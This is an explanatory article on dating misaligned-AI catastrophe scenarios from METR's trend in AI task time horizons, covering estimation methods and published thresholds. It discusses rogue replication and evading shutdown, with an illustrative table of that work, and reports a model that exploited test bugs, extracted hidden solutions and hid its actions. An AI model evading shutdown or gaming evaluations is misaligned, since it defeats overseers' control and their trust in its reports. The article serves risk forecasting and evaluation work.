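# Reading dates for misaligned-AI catastrophe scenarios from the trend in AI task length

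## What a task time horizon is and how a date is read from it

A task time horizon measures an AI agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the hours a skilled human would need for them. An AI agent here is a language model running inside software that lets it use tools and take many steps in a row without a person directing each one. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, published the first such measurements in March 2025. METR found that the horizon of the best models had grown exponentially for about six years, and forecasters have since extended this trend to estimate dates for future events.

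A misalignment scenario is a described sequence of events in which an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend causes a catastrophe. Such scenarios have no track record from which to estimate a frequency, but they involve work, such as research or software engineering, and a forecaster can ask when AI agents could do that work. The forecaster estimates how long the work would take a skilled human, then finds the date on which the trend in time horizons reaches that length. The date concerns only ability, since an agent able to do the work might not be inclined to do it, and people might stop one that was. *How do you measure an AI boom?* (The Star, 2026) notes that some readers have taken METR's chart as evidence of a coming apocalypse, although the chart does not measure the likelihood of an AI takeover.

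### From t-AGI to a measurement

The idea of rating AI by task length owes much to Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo (2023) proposed a scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that matches humans across the board. People had usually discussed AGI as a single threshold. On Ngo's scale, a system is a "t-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time t for the task. A 1-second AGI must be able to answer trivia questions and recognise objects in pictures. A 1-hour AGI must be able to do problem sets and most tasks in white-collar jobs, and a 1-month AGI must be able to found a start-up or supervise a large project. He thought a 1-year AGI would beat humans at basically everything, because projects that take longer than a year almost always split into parts that people can do without knowing the whole context.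 He judged the systems of 2023 to be 1-second AGIs, close to becoming 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years from becoming 1-hour AGIs.

Ngo argued that length matters so much because staying coherent over a long stretch is hard even for people, a long episode takes a model further from anything in its training, and training on long tasks takes more computing power and more real time. One commenter objected that what the human does during the month matters more than the month itself. Summarising a 10,000-page book and doing original research on a new kind of laser sensor might each take a person a month, yet the commenter expected models to manage the summary soon and the research never, unless there were new algorithms. Ngo agreed that models would not become able to do all one-month tasks at once, and claimed only that they would become able to do them closer together than one would otherwise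 expect. The dating method depends on that weaker claim, since it uses a scenario's length as a guide to its difficulty.

The same comment thread contains an early use of this method. A reader asked when agents would pursue goals coherently over several days. Ngo loosely rounded a day to 10,000 seconds, put current systems at one second, and guessed that t would grow tenfold every year and a half, which gave six to seven years. He called the answer haphazard. The reader expected growth to start slowly and then accelerate, because systems good at half-hour tasks would speed up AI research itself. Forecasters now do the same calculation with a measured horizon and growth rate instead of guesses.

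Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) published the measurements in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and credited Ngo with the idea of expressing AI capabilities in terms of human time. Their measure is much less demanding than his, so an agent with a one-hour horizon is not necessarily a 1-hour AGI. A t-AGI beats most experts on most cognitive tasks, whereas METR's horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, on tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

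### Whose hours, and hours of what

METR's procedure starts with a suite of tasks, originally 170. One of the short ones takes a person about three seconds (pick the shell script out of four file names), another about nine minutes (fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation), and one of the longer ones eight hours (make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster). METR then establishes each task's human working time, which is how long a skilled person needs to finish it, not counting time spent waiting. For most tasks, it pays professionals to work as quickly as they can, with broadly the same instructions and tools as the AI agent gets. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the figure. Where it has no usable human attempt, a researcher or outside expert estimates the time.

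The people METR times are low-context experts. They have about five years of relevant experience on average but, like a new hire or a freelancer, no prior knowledge of the particular project. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on a small set of METR's own software fixes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the agents' performance fitted the contractors' times, not the maintainers'. At those ratios, a 16-hour task on METR's scale would take someone who already knew the project one to three hours. An estimate of a scenario's length is comparable with METR's figures only if it assumes the same kind of low-context person.

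Because the people timed on each task already have the skills it needs, the time they take doesn't reflect how rare those skills are. Daniel Filan raised this in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview with a co-author of the paper. Multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation take about the same time for people who can do them, though far fewer people can do the second. Rein replied that METR wants to set expertise aside. Models already answer science questions at roughly PhD level but still struggle with tasks only slightly harder than booking a flight. He thinks task length, or something like the number of actions a task requires, comes closer to capturing what they lack, though he called this an open area. A horizon in hours is therefore a poor guide to any scenario task that is short but needs rare insight.

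A task also counts as long only if it is one connected piece of work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR keeps its measurements, gives the example of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems. These count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Debugging a complicated system counts as a long task when each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

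The 16 hours in a 16-hour horizon are human working time, not the agent's running time. METR (2026), in a January note by one of the paper's main authors, describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. According to METR, agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, partly because they write code faster and partly because they take fewer steps, looking up less and often getting a program right on the first try. An agent four times as fast as a person would get through a work month of 167 hours in about 42 hours, and it would not need to stop at night. A scenario whose tasks add up to months of human work could therefore unfold in much less time once an agent can do them.

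### The curve behind the number

No agent completes every task below some length and fails every task above it, so METR fits a curve. Agents attempt each task several times, METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail, and a logistic regression relates the chance of success to the task's human working time:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)$$

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is the task's human working time, and h and β are the two numbers that the regression estimates for each agent. The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when p is one half. That happens exactly when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon: the human working time of tasks that the agent completes half the time. The slope β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. (METR uses natural logarithms on the right as well, which changes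 the size of β and nothing else.)

An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling has a 65% chance of completing an eight-hour task, because that task is one doubling shorter than the horizon and so the log-odds of success are 0.6. Its chance is 35% on a 32-hour task and 92% on a one-hour task, which is four doublings below the horizon. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%, here a little over three hours. The ratio of about five is in line with the original paper, where models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

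"Half the time" could mean that an agent solves half of all tasks of that length or that it has an even chance on each, and METR says the truth is between the two. Of the tasks near its horizon, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. A forecaster who uses the curve to give an agent a 50% chance of carrying out one particular scenario is therefore averaging over scenarios that the agent would nearly always carry out and others that it never would.

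Agents sometimes fail trivially easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming flatter. In a March post on its modelling choices, METR (2026) refitted the curve for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 after changing every failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. This lowered the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its record.

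### From horizon to date

If the best horizon doubles at a steady rate, its logarithm plotted against time is a straight line, and reading off a date takes one line of algebra. The doubling time is the calendar time in which the best measured horizon doubles. The required horizon is the horizon an agent would need to carry out the scenario, at a stated success rate. After n doublings the present horizon has grown by a factor of 2 to the power n, so the number of doublings still needed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two horizons:

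$$\text{trend date} = \text{today} + \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{required horizon}}{\text{present horizon}}\right)$$

Suppose the 50% horizon is now 16 hours, the scenario needs 167 hours (the figure Kwa and colleagues use for a month of work), and the doubling time is four months. The horizon must grow by a factor of 10.4, which is about 3.4 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 10.4), so the trend date is about 13.5 months away. The first three doublings take a year and bring the horizon to 128 hours, and growing from 128 to 167 hours takes another month and a half.

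These are round numbers for illustration. METR has since added much longer tasks to its suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying a report in The Information, gives a horizon of about a work week and a doubling time of 3.6 months as of November 2026. If a work week is 40 hours, those figures would shorten the wait to about seven and a half months.

"Today" in the formula means the date assigned to the present horizon. METR plots each model at the date its developer announced it, so a developer may have an equally capable system in house some time before the trend date.

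The date depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the two horizons, so it shifts less than proportionally when either horizon is wrong. A scenario that needed ten times as much work, 1,670 hours, would move the date in the example by a little over 13 months. An error in the doubling time changes the wait proportionally. At seven months, the long-run figure in the original paper, the same 3.4 doublings take almost two years. The doubling time seems to be the more reliable measurement, however. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which moves the date by not quite five months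 at a four-month doubling time. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which would distort the doubling time too.

The formula leaves out four corrections, most of which push the date later. If one failure would expose the agent, the scenario requires a success rate much higher than 50%, and the horizon at a higher rate is shorter. Real work is messier than METR's tasks, with unclear goals and results that no program can score, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents had only a 46% success rate in October on the company's own research tasks of two to four hours. The trend describes software and research tasks, while METR's January note reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. Human working time also excludes the days spent waiting for an experiment to run, a delivery to arrive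 or another person to decide, and a longer horizon does not shorten those waits.

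## Estimating the human working time of a scenario's tasks

The formula's required horizon is the length of one task, but a scenario contains many. After splitting a scenario into tasks, a forecaster must estimate how many hours each would take people. For each task, the forecaster decides what finished product counts as success and whose hours to count, chooses an estimation method, and gives the result as a range. The date depends on the longest indivisible task, meaning one that people could not split into separately done parts without losing context the work needs.

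### Why total effort gives the wrong date

Suppose ten people spend ten months on a project, for a total of 100 person-months, or 16,700 hours at 167 hours a month. If each piece of the work takes a week or less, and a newcomer could do any piece from written instructions, the project contains no task longer than 40 hours. An agent with a horizon of about 40 hours could attempt every piece, and its operator could run many copies in parallel. Going from 40 hours to 16,700 takes 8.7 doublings. At a doubling time of four months, a forecaster who used the total effort as the task length would get a date almost three years too late.

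Total effort still affects how much computing power the agents would use, and the number of pieces affects how reliably they must do each one. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo separated team size from working time by defining a (t, n)-AGI as a system that beats any group of n people working together for time t. He said that by superintelligence he typically means a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI.

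The required horizon depends on the longest piece, rather than the typical piece or the total. If 99 pieces take an afternoon each and one takes 500 hours, the required horizon is 500 hours.

Finding the indivisible pieces takes some imagination, because records only show how people actually divided the work. An employee who spent a year on one project may have done fifty separate one-week jobs. A practical test is to imagine an equally skilled stranger taking over halfway through a task with good written notes. The task divides at that point if the stranger could carry on after an hour or two of reading, but not if they would have to redo most of the work to understand the notes.

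### Whether long projects always divide

Ngo claimed that projects of more than a year can almost always be divided into shorter tasks. His example was the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took humans far longer than a year, though he granted that having the full context often helps people. If he is right, no scenario requires a horizon longer than about 2,000 hours.

The objection is that somebody has to choose the parts, pass results between them and notice when one has gone wrong, and that this is itself a long task. The finished proof of Fermat's Last Theorem can be divided into lemmas, but mathematicians did not have that division while they were looking for the proof. Similarly, when a forecaster splits a scenario into tasks, the agent would still have to find the split for itself. On Ngo's scale, a 1-month AGI is enough to supervise large projects. Large projects last much longer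 than a month, so he may have expected supervision to be divisible too, with each supervisor working from the previous one's records.

The commenter who raised research on a new laser sensor was describing his own work. After a month or two of puzzling over the design, he had concepts that let him list the consequences of any proposed change almost at once. He argued that the learning he did in those months was what mattered, and it is hard to see how a series of strangers working an hour each could have done it. Ngo replied that his framework calls for a 1-month AGI here, which accepts that this piece of work is about a month long. Another commenter pointed to tasks that take people more than a year, such as learning higher mathematics from scratch or becoming a surgeon. Models get much of that kind of learning from training, so this objection matters mainly for scenarios that need skills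 nobody has yet written down.

A forecaster can avoid settling this dispute in general by listing coordination as a separate task, with the hours that the coordinator actually works. In the ten-month project, a coordinator who spends five hours a week on the job works about 217 hours, and a full-time one works 1,670. If nobody could take over the role midway, the required horizon rises from 40 hours to one of those figures, which makes the date about 10 or 22 months later at a four-month doubling time. The dispute therefore matters a good deal for projects made of many small parts, but little for a scenario that already contains a long indivisible task of another kind.

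### Fixing the product and the person

A forecaster can't estimate how long a task takes without first defining what counts as finishing it. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, a method for predicting human times from AI results, turned each of 38 machine-learning competitions into three tasks: making a valid submission, scoring above the median, and winning a medal. The estimated human time was much shorter for a valid submission than for the other two, though "enter the competition" could describe any of the three. METR defines most of its test tasks by written instructions, the files a person starts with, and a scoring program with a pass mark. A scenario task needs an equivalent of each, including a statement of what the agent has at the start.

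Some work has no natural end, because extra hours always improve the result. For a group of research-engineering tasks of this kind, Kwa and colleagues fixed the time instead of the standard. People had eight hours to score as high as they could, and Kwa and colleagues set the pass mark at the average score of those who worked seven to nine hours. A forecaster can likewise ask what standard a skilled person would reach in 40 hours, and whether the scenario requires a higher one.

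The person should be a low-context expert, because METR measures how long such experts take. One of the software fixes behind the 5-to-18-fold gap took a maintainer five minutes and an outside contractor 81 minutes. Another took the maintainer 20 minutes and the contractor 113, and the contractor's version still needed changes before METR could have used it.

A forecaster who uses an insider's time estimate without adjusting it could therefore underestimate the task's length by 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. At a four-month doubling time, that makes the forecast date 9 to 17 months too early. The correction is uncertain because it comes from five fixes to one codebase, and it probably shrinks for longer tasks. When METR staff watched recordings of 50 human attempts, they found that people doing 5-to-15-minute tasks spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working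 out how to submit an answer. That overhead hardly matters in a task of several weeks. Kwa and colleagues also note that new hires begin to complete their onboarding after about a month, so an outsider on a task of several hundred hours would become something like an insider partway through.

A scenario may also span several fields that no single person has mastered. It makes sense to time each task with its own specialist and leave out the years of study, as METR does. It is harder to justify leaving out the time spent acquiring unpublished know-how. One commenter on Ngo's post said that the physicist Ed Witten can answer some string theory questions within a second, using intuitions that he built up over many years and that appear nowhere on the internet. The commenter wanted the human on Ngo's scale to start with only the knowledge that people have written down repeatedly. Ngo thought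 it unfair to test an AI on the very questions an expert has been studying. The commenter's rule seems safer for a forecaster. If a task is quick only for people with unpublished know-how, its length should include the time it takes to acquire that know-how.

### Timing people and asking them to guess

The most direct way to find a task's human working time is to pay people to do it and time them. Kwa and colleagues collected over 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, and still had to estimate the length of 21 tasks. Longer tasks take far more hours to time. Timing three people on a 167-hour task takes about 500 hours, so five such tasks would take about as many hours as METR's whole original suite, even if nobody failed. Nobody can time people on a harmful scenario task, so the forecaster has to time harmless work of the same kind and size, or compare the task with work that others have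 already timed or estimated. METR's tasks offer some reference points. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, with the rules inferred from examples, took people 56 minutes. METR estimates that rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it would take an expert software engineer more than 20 hours.

Timed attempts have their own bias, because METR counts only the successful ones. Of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, 286 succeeded. In the AXRP interview, Rein gave several reasons for dropping the rest: METR may have matched the wrong expert to the task, people get bored, and the bonuses METR paid for success gave people a reason to abandon hard tasks early. *Think Fast* (2026), which studies the time horizons of models that answer without writing out their reasoning, also bases its human times only on correct attempts, which were 495 of 733.

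Dropping failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose ten people try a task, four finish in about five hours, and six are still working when they reach an eight-hour limit. The task is rated at five hours, although a typical person needs more than eight. Kwa and colleagues expect the effect to be strongest on their longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, and they think those ratings may be too low. If a forecaster estimates the length of a scenario's task without dropping the failures, the required horizon will be too long relative to METR's scale and the forecast date too late. Rein mentioned survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, as a remedy. It would use the fact that a person had not finished by a certain time, but it needs more attempts per task than METR had.

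Expert estimates take much less work to collect than measured times. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a set of test tasks written by people with backgrounds such as consulting, investment banking and corporate law, compares the two. Experts who had neither written nor reviewed the tasks carried out 96 of them from scratch. The estimates for those tasks averaged 1.70 hours and the measured times 1.37, so the estimates were about 24% too high. (The paper gives 33%, but it compares the measured times with the average estimate for the whole benchmark, 1.82 hours.) At a four-month doubling time, a 24% error shifts the date by a little over a month. A scenario task is likely to be harder to estimate, because the test tasks were short and well specified. Individual errors in opposite directions also partly cancel in an average, but not when the date depends on one task.

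Estimates can also be too low. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of real repairs to open-source software, for which annotators estimated how long an engineer would need after already spending a few hours with the code. Kwa and colleagues found that the annotators underestimated how long outside contractors take on the easiest repairs. Using those estimates, they got a doubling time of about 70 days for the models of 2024, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks, and they suspect that the estimates account for some of the difference. An error that is larger for short tasks than for long ones changes the slope of the trend as well as its level.

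A forecaster could ask a language model, instead of a person, to estimate how long a task would take. *AgentTime* (2026) asked the AI models Fable 5 and Sol how long tasks would take a skilled human. Replacing "a skilled human professional" with "a human expert" in the question changed the answers by only about 3%. In one case the two models answered 240,000 and 250,000 minutes, or roughly 4,000 hours. But models that have learned from much the same text could share an error, so their agreement is weak evidence. Liu and colleagues compared estimates from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 with recorded human times on cybersecurity puzzles. Both models ranked the puzzles in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times. On SWE-bench Verified, both models' estimates fell in too narrow a range, which made the longer tasks harder to tell apart.

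### Using records of past projects

Staffing records and timesheets cover work lasting months, which would be too expensive for almost anyone to time on purpose. Rein suggested that one way for METR to keep measuring as tasks get longer is to draw tasks from work people have already done. Such records need several adjustments before they can be used to date a scenario. They usually give total effort, so the forecaster still has to find the longest indivisible task within it. They may count meetings and idle days, which human working time leaves out. Insiders probably did much of the work, and they would have been faster than the people METR times, at least on the shorter pieces. Records are also easier to find for finished projects, which creates the same bias as dropping failed attempts. These errors push in different directions, and there is no good reason to expect them to cancel out.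 Records are most useful for checking a guess. For example, they might show that work an expert estimates at two weeks has never taken anyone less than three months.

### Predicting human times from AI results

BRIDGE avoids new human timing by inferring a task's length from which AI models succeed at it. Liu and colleagues borrowed a model from educational testing, item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of pupils together from a table of right and wrong answers. Here the pupils are AI models and the questions are tasks:

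$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

The ability of the AI model is θ, the difficulty of the task is b, and a measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. Difficulty on this scale has no units, so Liu and colleagues converted it to human hours by fitting a straight line between b and the logarithm of the human time for METR's 170 tasks. The line accounted for 81% of the variation. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the human time by about 2.26, so a task three units harder than a one-hour task should take a person about 11.5 hours.

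They then predicted times for tasks outside METR's suite. For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity puzzles, 92.3% of the predictions fell between half and double the recorded human time, an error that moves a date by at most one doubling time. However, the predictions accounted for only 45% of the variation between puzzles. The recorded times were also first-solve times from competitions, so they reflect the fastest entrants, whereas METR averages over successful people. The method works well with missing data. Liu and colleagues had results for 51% of possible model-task pairs, and when they discarded half of those, the new difficulty estimates had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the originals.

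BRIDGE's main weakness for dating scenarios is that it needs tasks that some model can already do. Liu and colleagues left out every Cybench puzzle that no model had solved, because the estimated difficulty of such puzzles is unreliable. The task that sets a scenario's required horizon is usually one that no model can yet do. BRIDGE could help with a scenario's shorter tasks if someone had built scored versions of them and run several models on each. Another weakness is that it assumes tasks that are hard for AI take people a long time, so it would estimate hours of human work for a job that takes a person two minutes with a mouse but that most models fail.

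### Stating the result as a range

Errors in estimates of task length tend to multiply rather than add, so forecasters should use ratios to set the range around an estimate. If a forecaster thinks a task could take as little as 20 hours or as much as 180, the central estimate should be 60 hours, which is three times the low end and a third of the high end. This range covers 3.2 doublings, or just over a year if the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months.

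The required horizon is the length of the longest task. Because task lengths are uncertain, it tends to exceed the highest central estimate. Suppose three tasks each have a central estimate of 100 hours, with even odds that the true figure is higher or lower, and that the errors are independent. All three take less than 100 hours only one time in eight, so there is a seven-in-eight chance that the longest takes more. A forecaster can allow for this by drawing a random length for each task from its range, noting the longest, and repeating the process many times.

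### An illustration with rogue replication

METR wrote up rogue replication as a threat model in 2024 and has since used it to assess new systems. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR described it as AI systems being able to acquire and maintain the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and to evade shutdown. That definition gives three stages. The last two, maintaining resources and evading shutdown, have no natural end point, so the forecaster has to choose one. The table assumes the system must stay running for three months. The hours in the table are illustrative and don't come from METR.

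| Stage | Kind of work | Total hours (illustrative) | Longest indivisible task, in hours (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring resources | Many similar jobs that separate copies could do | 200–1,000 | 10–40 |
| Maintaining them | Recurring upkeep | 500–5,000 | 5–20 |
| Evading shutdown | Connected work against people who respond | 100–1,000 | 40–300 |

Evading shutdown involves the least total work but sets the required horizon, at 40 to 300 hours with a centre of about 110. Its longest task takes that long because opponents react, so each decision depends on what has already happened. METR thought the scenario was out of reach of the agents of the time for a similar reason, as it expected an agent in adversarial conditions to need significant reliability at much more complex operations. Upkeep takes the most hours but hardly affects the date. Using the total for all the stages,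 about 2,400 hours at the centre of its range, instead of 110 would make the date about 18 months later. If directing the whole effort counts as a further task and takes the month that Ngo allotted to supervising a large project, the required horizon rises from 110 hours to 167 and the date becomes about two and a half months later.

METR judged horizons below 20 hours too short for rogue replication, and the illustrative range starts at twice that. But METR has given reasons not to use this scenario alone as a threshold. Rein said in 2025 that the threat METR then worried about most was AI rapidly accelerating AI progress. The Codex-Max evaluation warns that AI systems might contribute to a takeover without either speeding up research tenfold or replicating, for instance by sabotaging work at AI developers. METR left general sabotage out of that evaluation, partly because it had found it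 hard to decide which kinds to cover. Without a defined finished product, it is also hard to estimate how many human working hours sabotage would take. Its longest indivisible task might be shorter than any in the table, and a date for rogue replication would then come too late to serve as a warning.

### Why a campaign's duration is not its working time

Forecasters might hope to replace these estimates with data on how long real attacks have lasted. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected some of the relevant figures to classify people who might misuse AI. One of the six attributes in the classification is how long an actor pursues a harmful objective, including preparation, with five tiers from under 24 hours to six months or more. Zhang calls this attribute a "time horizon", but it is unrelated to METR's measure.

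The figures for physical attacks come from a database of 1,360 terrorism cases in the United States, of which 272 had usable dates. Planning took less than a day in about one in twenty of those cases, up to 20 days in a quarter, up to 95 in half, and up to 285 in three quarters. Zhang also gives 20 to 95 days as the range of the middle half, which doesn't fit those quartiles. For computer intrusions, Zhang uses the security company Mandiant's records of how long attackers were inside a network before being detected. The median in 2025 was 14 days. About 42% of intrusions lasted a week or less, and about 12% lasted more than six months. Zhang acknowledges that the terrorism data cover preparation while the intrusion data cover the attack itself, and treats both only as rough proxies.

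Neither set of figures measures hours of work. Over 95 days, one person planning for an hour a day puts in 95 hours, while four people working full-time put in about 2,200. Zhang classifies the size of the group separately, from a lone individual to organisations of more than a hundred people. Duration also includes waiting, and Zhang notes that a patient actor can hold off until conditions are favourable. The intrusion figures also depend on the defenders, because they count time only until somebody notices the attacker. If the median fell from 14 days to seven, the cause could be quicker detection, with no change in how much work the attackers had done.

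## Required horizons that published analyses have set

Most published analyses set a required horizon by choosing a round amount of human work and arguing that an agent able to do it would be dangerous, or that an agent unable to do it would not be. Few build the horizon from a list of tasks. The figures range from 20 hours to 2,000, partly because the analyses differ on what a scenario involves and partly because they differ on how METR's hours relate to real work.

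### METR's ceiling of 20 hours

METR published the most explicit of these analyses in November 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It assessed whether OpenAI's next six months of development could produce a system capable of AI research automation or rogue replication. AI research automation means that AI makes researchers more than ten times as fast, or otherwise sets off a very rapid run of AI improving AI. METR regards both capabilities as precursors of an AI takeover, and thinks the risk of takeover is probably low as long as AI systems have neither.

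METR measured a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's new model, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to almost six hours, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. To project how long OpenAI's horizons might become, METR resampled its data many times and estimated the new model's horizon and the growth rate for OpenAI's models from each resample. It extended each growth rate from a starting point 60 days before the model's release, because OpenAI might have had an equally capable system in-house by then. At a four-month doubling time, that offset makes every later horizon about 40% longer. For each future date, METR then took the 97.5th percentile of the projected horizons.

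This gave 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Extending the central estimate over the same period, including the offset, gives about five and a half hours at a seven-month doubling time and nine hours at a four-month one, so METR's figure was deliberately high. METR thought most ways of extrapolating would stay below 20 hours, and it adopted that as its ceiling. Rounding up to 20 hours adds a margin of a little over two months at the four-month doubling time. METR chose the 60-day figure before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject, and says that confidential information it received later supports the ceiling.

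METR then reasoned that an agent at the ceiling would probably fail more than half the time at projects that take an expert over 20 hours, such as writing an efficient program for perfect play in ultimate tic-tac-toe. Unless reliability improved, its 80% horizon would be about a quarter of its 50% horizon, so it would fail more than one time in five at day-long tasks like building an expert AI for a new board game. METR also expected agents to do worse in real settings than on its tests. Agents that could solve many hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In a METR trial, AI tools from early 2025 gave experienced open-source developers little or no speed-up, even though the best models already had horizons of about an hour.

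On research automation, METR estimates that reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code takes more than a tenth of the time a person would have needed to write it, at least in some areas. If checking takes 15% of that time, the speed-up cannot exceed 6.7 times, even if the AI writes the code instantly. A tenfold speed-up therefore requires agents whose work people hardly check, and METR did not expect that of agents with such failure rates. METR also thought this unreliability made rogue replication less likely. It concluded that the risk of takeover from OpenAI's agents over those six months was very low, provided that progress stayed on trend.

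### Why the ceiling is only a lower limit

The 20-hour figure is METR's projection of the horizon OpenAI could plausibly reach by spring 2026, not an estimate of the length of any task in either scenario. METR judged that each precursor requires a horizon longer than 20 hours, which could mean 25 hours or 2,000. A forecaster who enters 20 hours in the formula therefore gets the earliest date that METR's judgement allows, and has no reason to think that date likely.

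The evidence for the lower limit was fairly weak. METR's test suite could barely register a 20-hour horizon. To find the highest possible score, METR constructed a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task. Its horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes once METR left out seven tasks it thought might be faulty. The direct evidence on longer work came from two projects that METR scored by hand and estimated would each take a skilled programmer over 20 hours. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed all five attempts at each, counting runs by an earlier version of it. METR also relied on unverified assurances from OpenAI, for example that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's abilities.

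One of METR's supporting reasons has since weakened. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes new data suggesting that more recent models do speed developers up materially. The raw figures probably understate the effect, because some developers declined to take part or held back work they expected AI to speed up.

### What METR measured afterwards

METR had projected an upper bound of 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026. That month, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) described METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. This was twice the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from two months earlier, so OpenAI's own progress had stayed well below the bound, while a competitor had come close to it. The interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, so METR could not say with confidence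 whether Opus 4.6 was below 20 hours. By then METR had moved to a larger task suite, version 1.1, which it already called nearly saturated.

In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done, and did so more often than any other publicly tested model. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if METR counts the cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR considers none of the values reliable.

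Those two values are 4.6 doublings apart, or about a year and a half at a four-month doubling time. A horizon of 11.3 hours would put Sol below METR's ceiling, while 270 hours would put it past METR's one-month (167-hour) milestone. The same scoring choice made little difference for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon rose only to about 3 hours 50 minutes when METR counted its cheating as success.

The work-week horizon that Faisal relayed for November 2026 is twice METR's ceiling. If it is right, an agent's horizon is no longer a reason to rule out either precursor, but neither has necessarily arrived. In METR's capability update for that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in the title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

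METR has begun to measure research acceleration directly. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a study for which METR worked at Anthropic from August to October, with access to training data, computing records and results from unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers cannot check much of this.

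METR's tenfold precursor concerns how fast researchers work, while Anthropic's "twice as fast" concerns how fast the models improve, which also depends on computing power. A tenfold gain in researchers' speed would probably produce much less than a tenfold gain in progress, so "twice as fast" should not be read as a fifth of the way to the precursor. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees put their own speed-up at as much as 12 times, which would cross METR's line if taken literally. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company.

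### A month or a year of work

Kwa and colleagues chose the 167-hour month to mark the arrival of economically transformative AI, based partly on Ngo's 1-month AGI and partly on how long new hires take to settle in. Ngo's scale is more demanding than METR's, so a date for his milestone read from METR's trend is likely to be too early. METR's month also doesn't directly measure danger.

In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) drew on a two-day workshop with 20 participants to propose safeguards that AI companies should have in place by the time agents automate most of their research and engineering. They defined that point as when losing the agents would reduce a company's productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. They treated the ability to do tasks that take human researchers weeks only as a warning sign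 that the point is near. Projecting METR's trend, they expected agents to complete week-long software tasks by early 2027. Since most of the safeguards would take over two years to prepare, they argued that companies should already have started.

A forum post from the same year, *How large of a breakthrough is necessary for dangerous AI?*, sets a requirement for the catastrophe itself. It covers only catastrophes that autonomous AI systems cause without human misuse and that kill at least 100 million people. The post estimates that causing one would take many decades or even centuries of skilled labour, and uses one work-year (2,000 hours) as a lower bound. The longest horizon at the time was two hours, so reaching 2,000 hours would take about ten doublings, or about five years at one doubling every six months.

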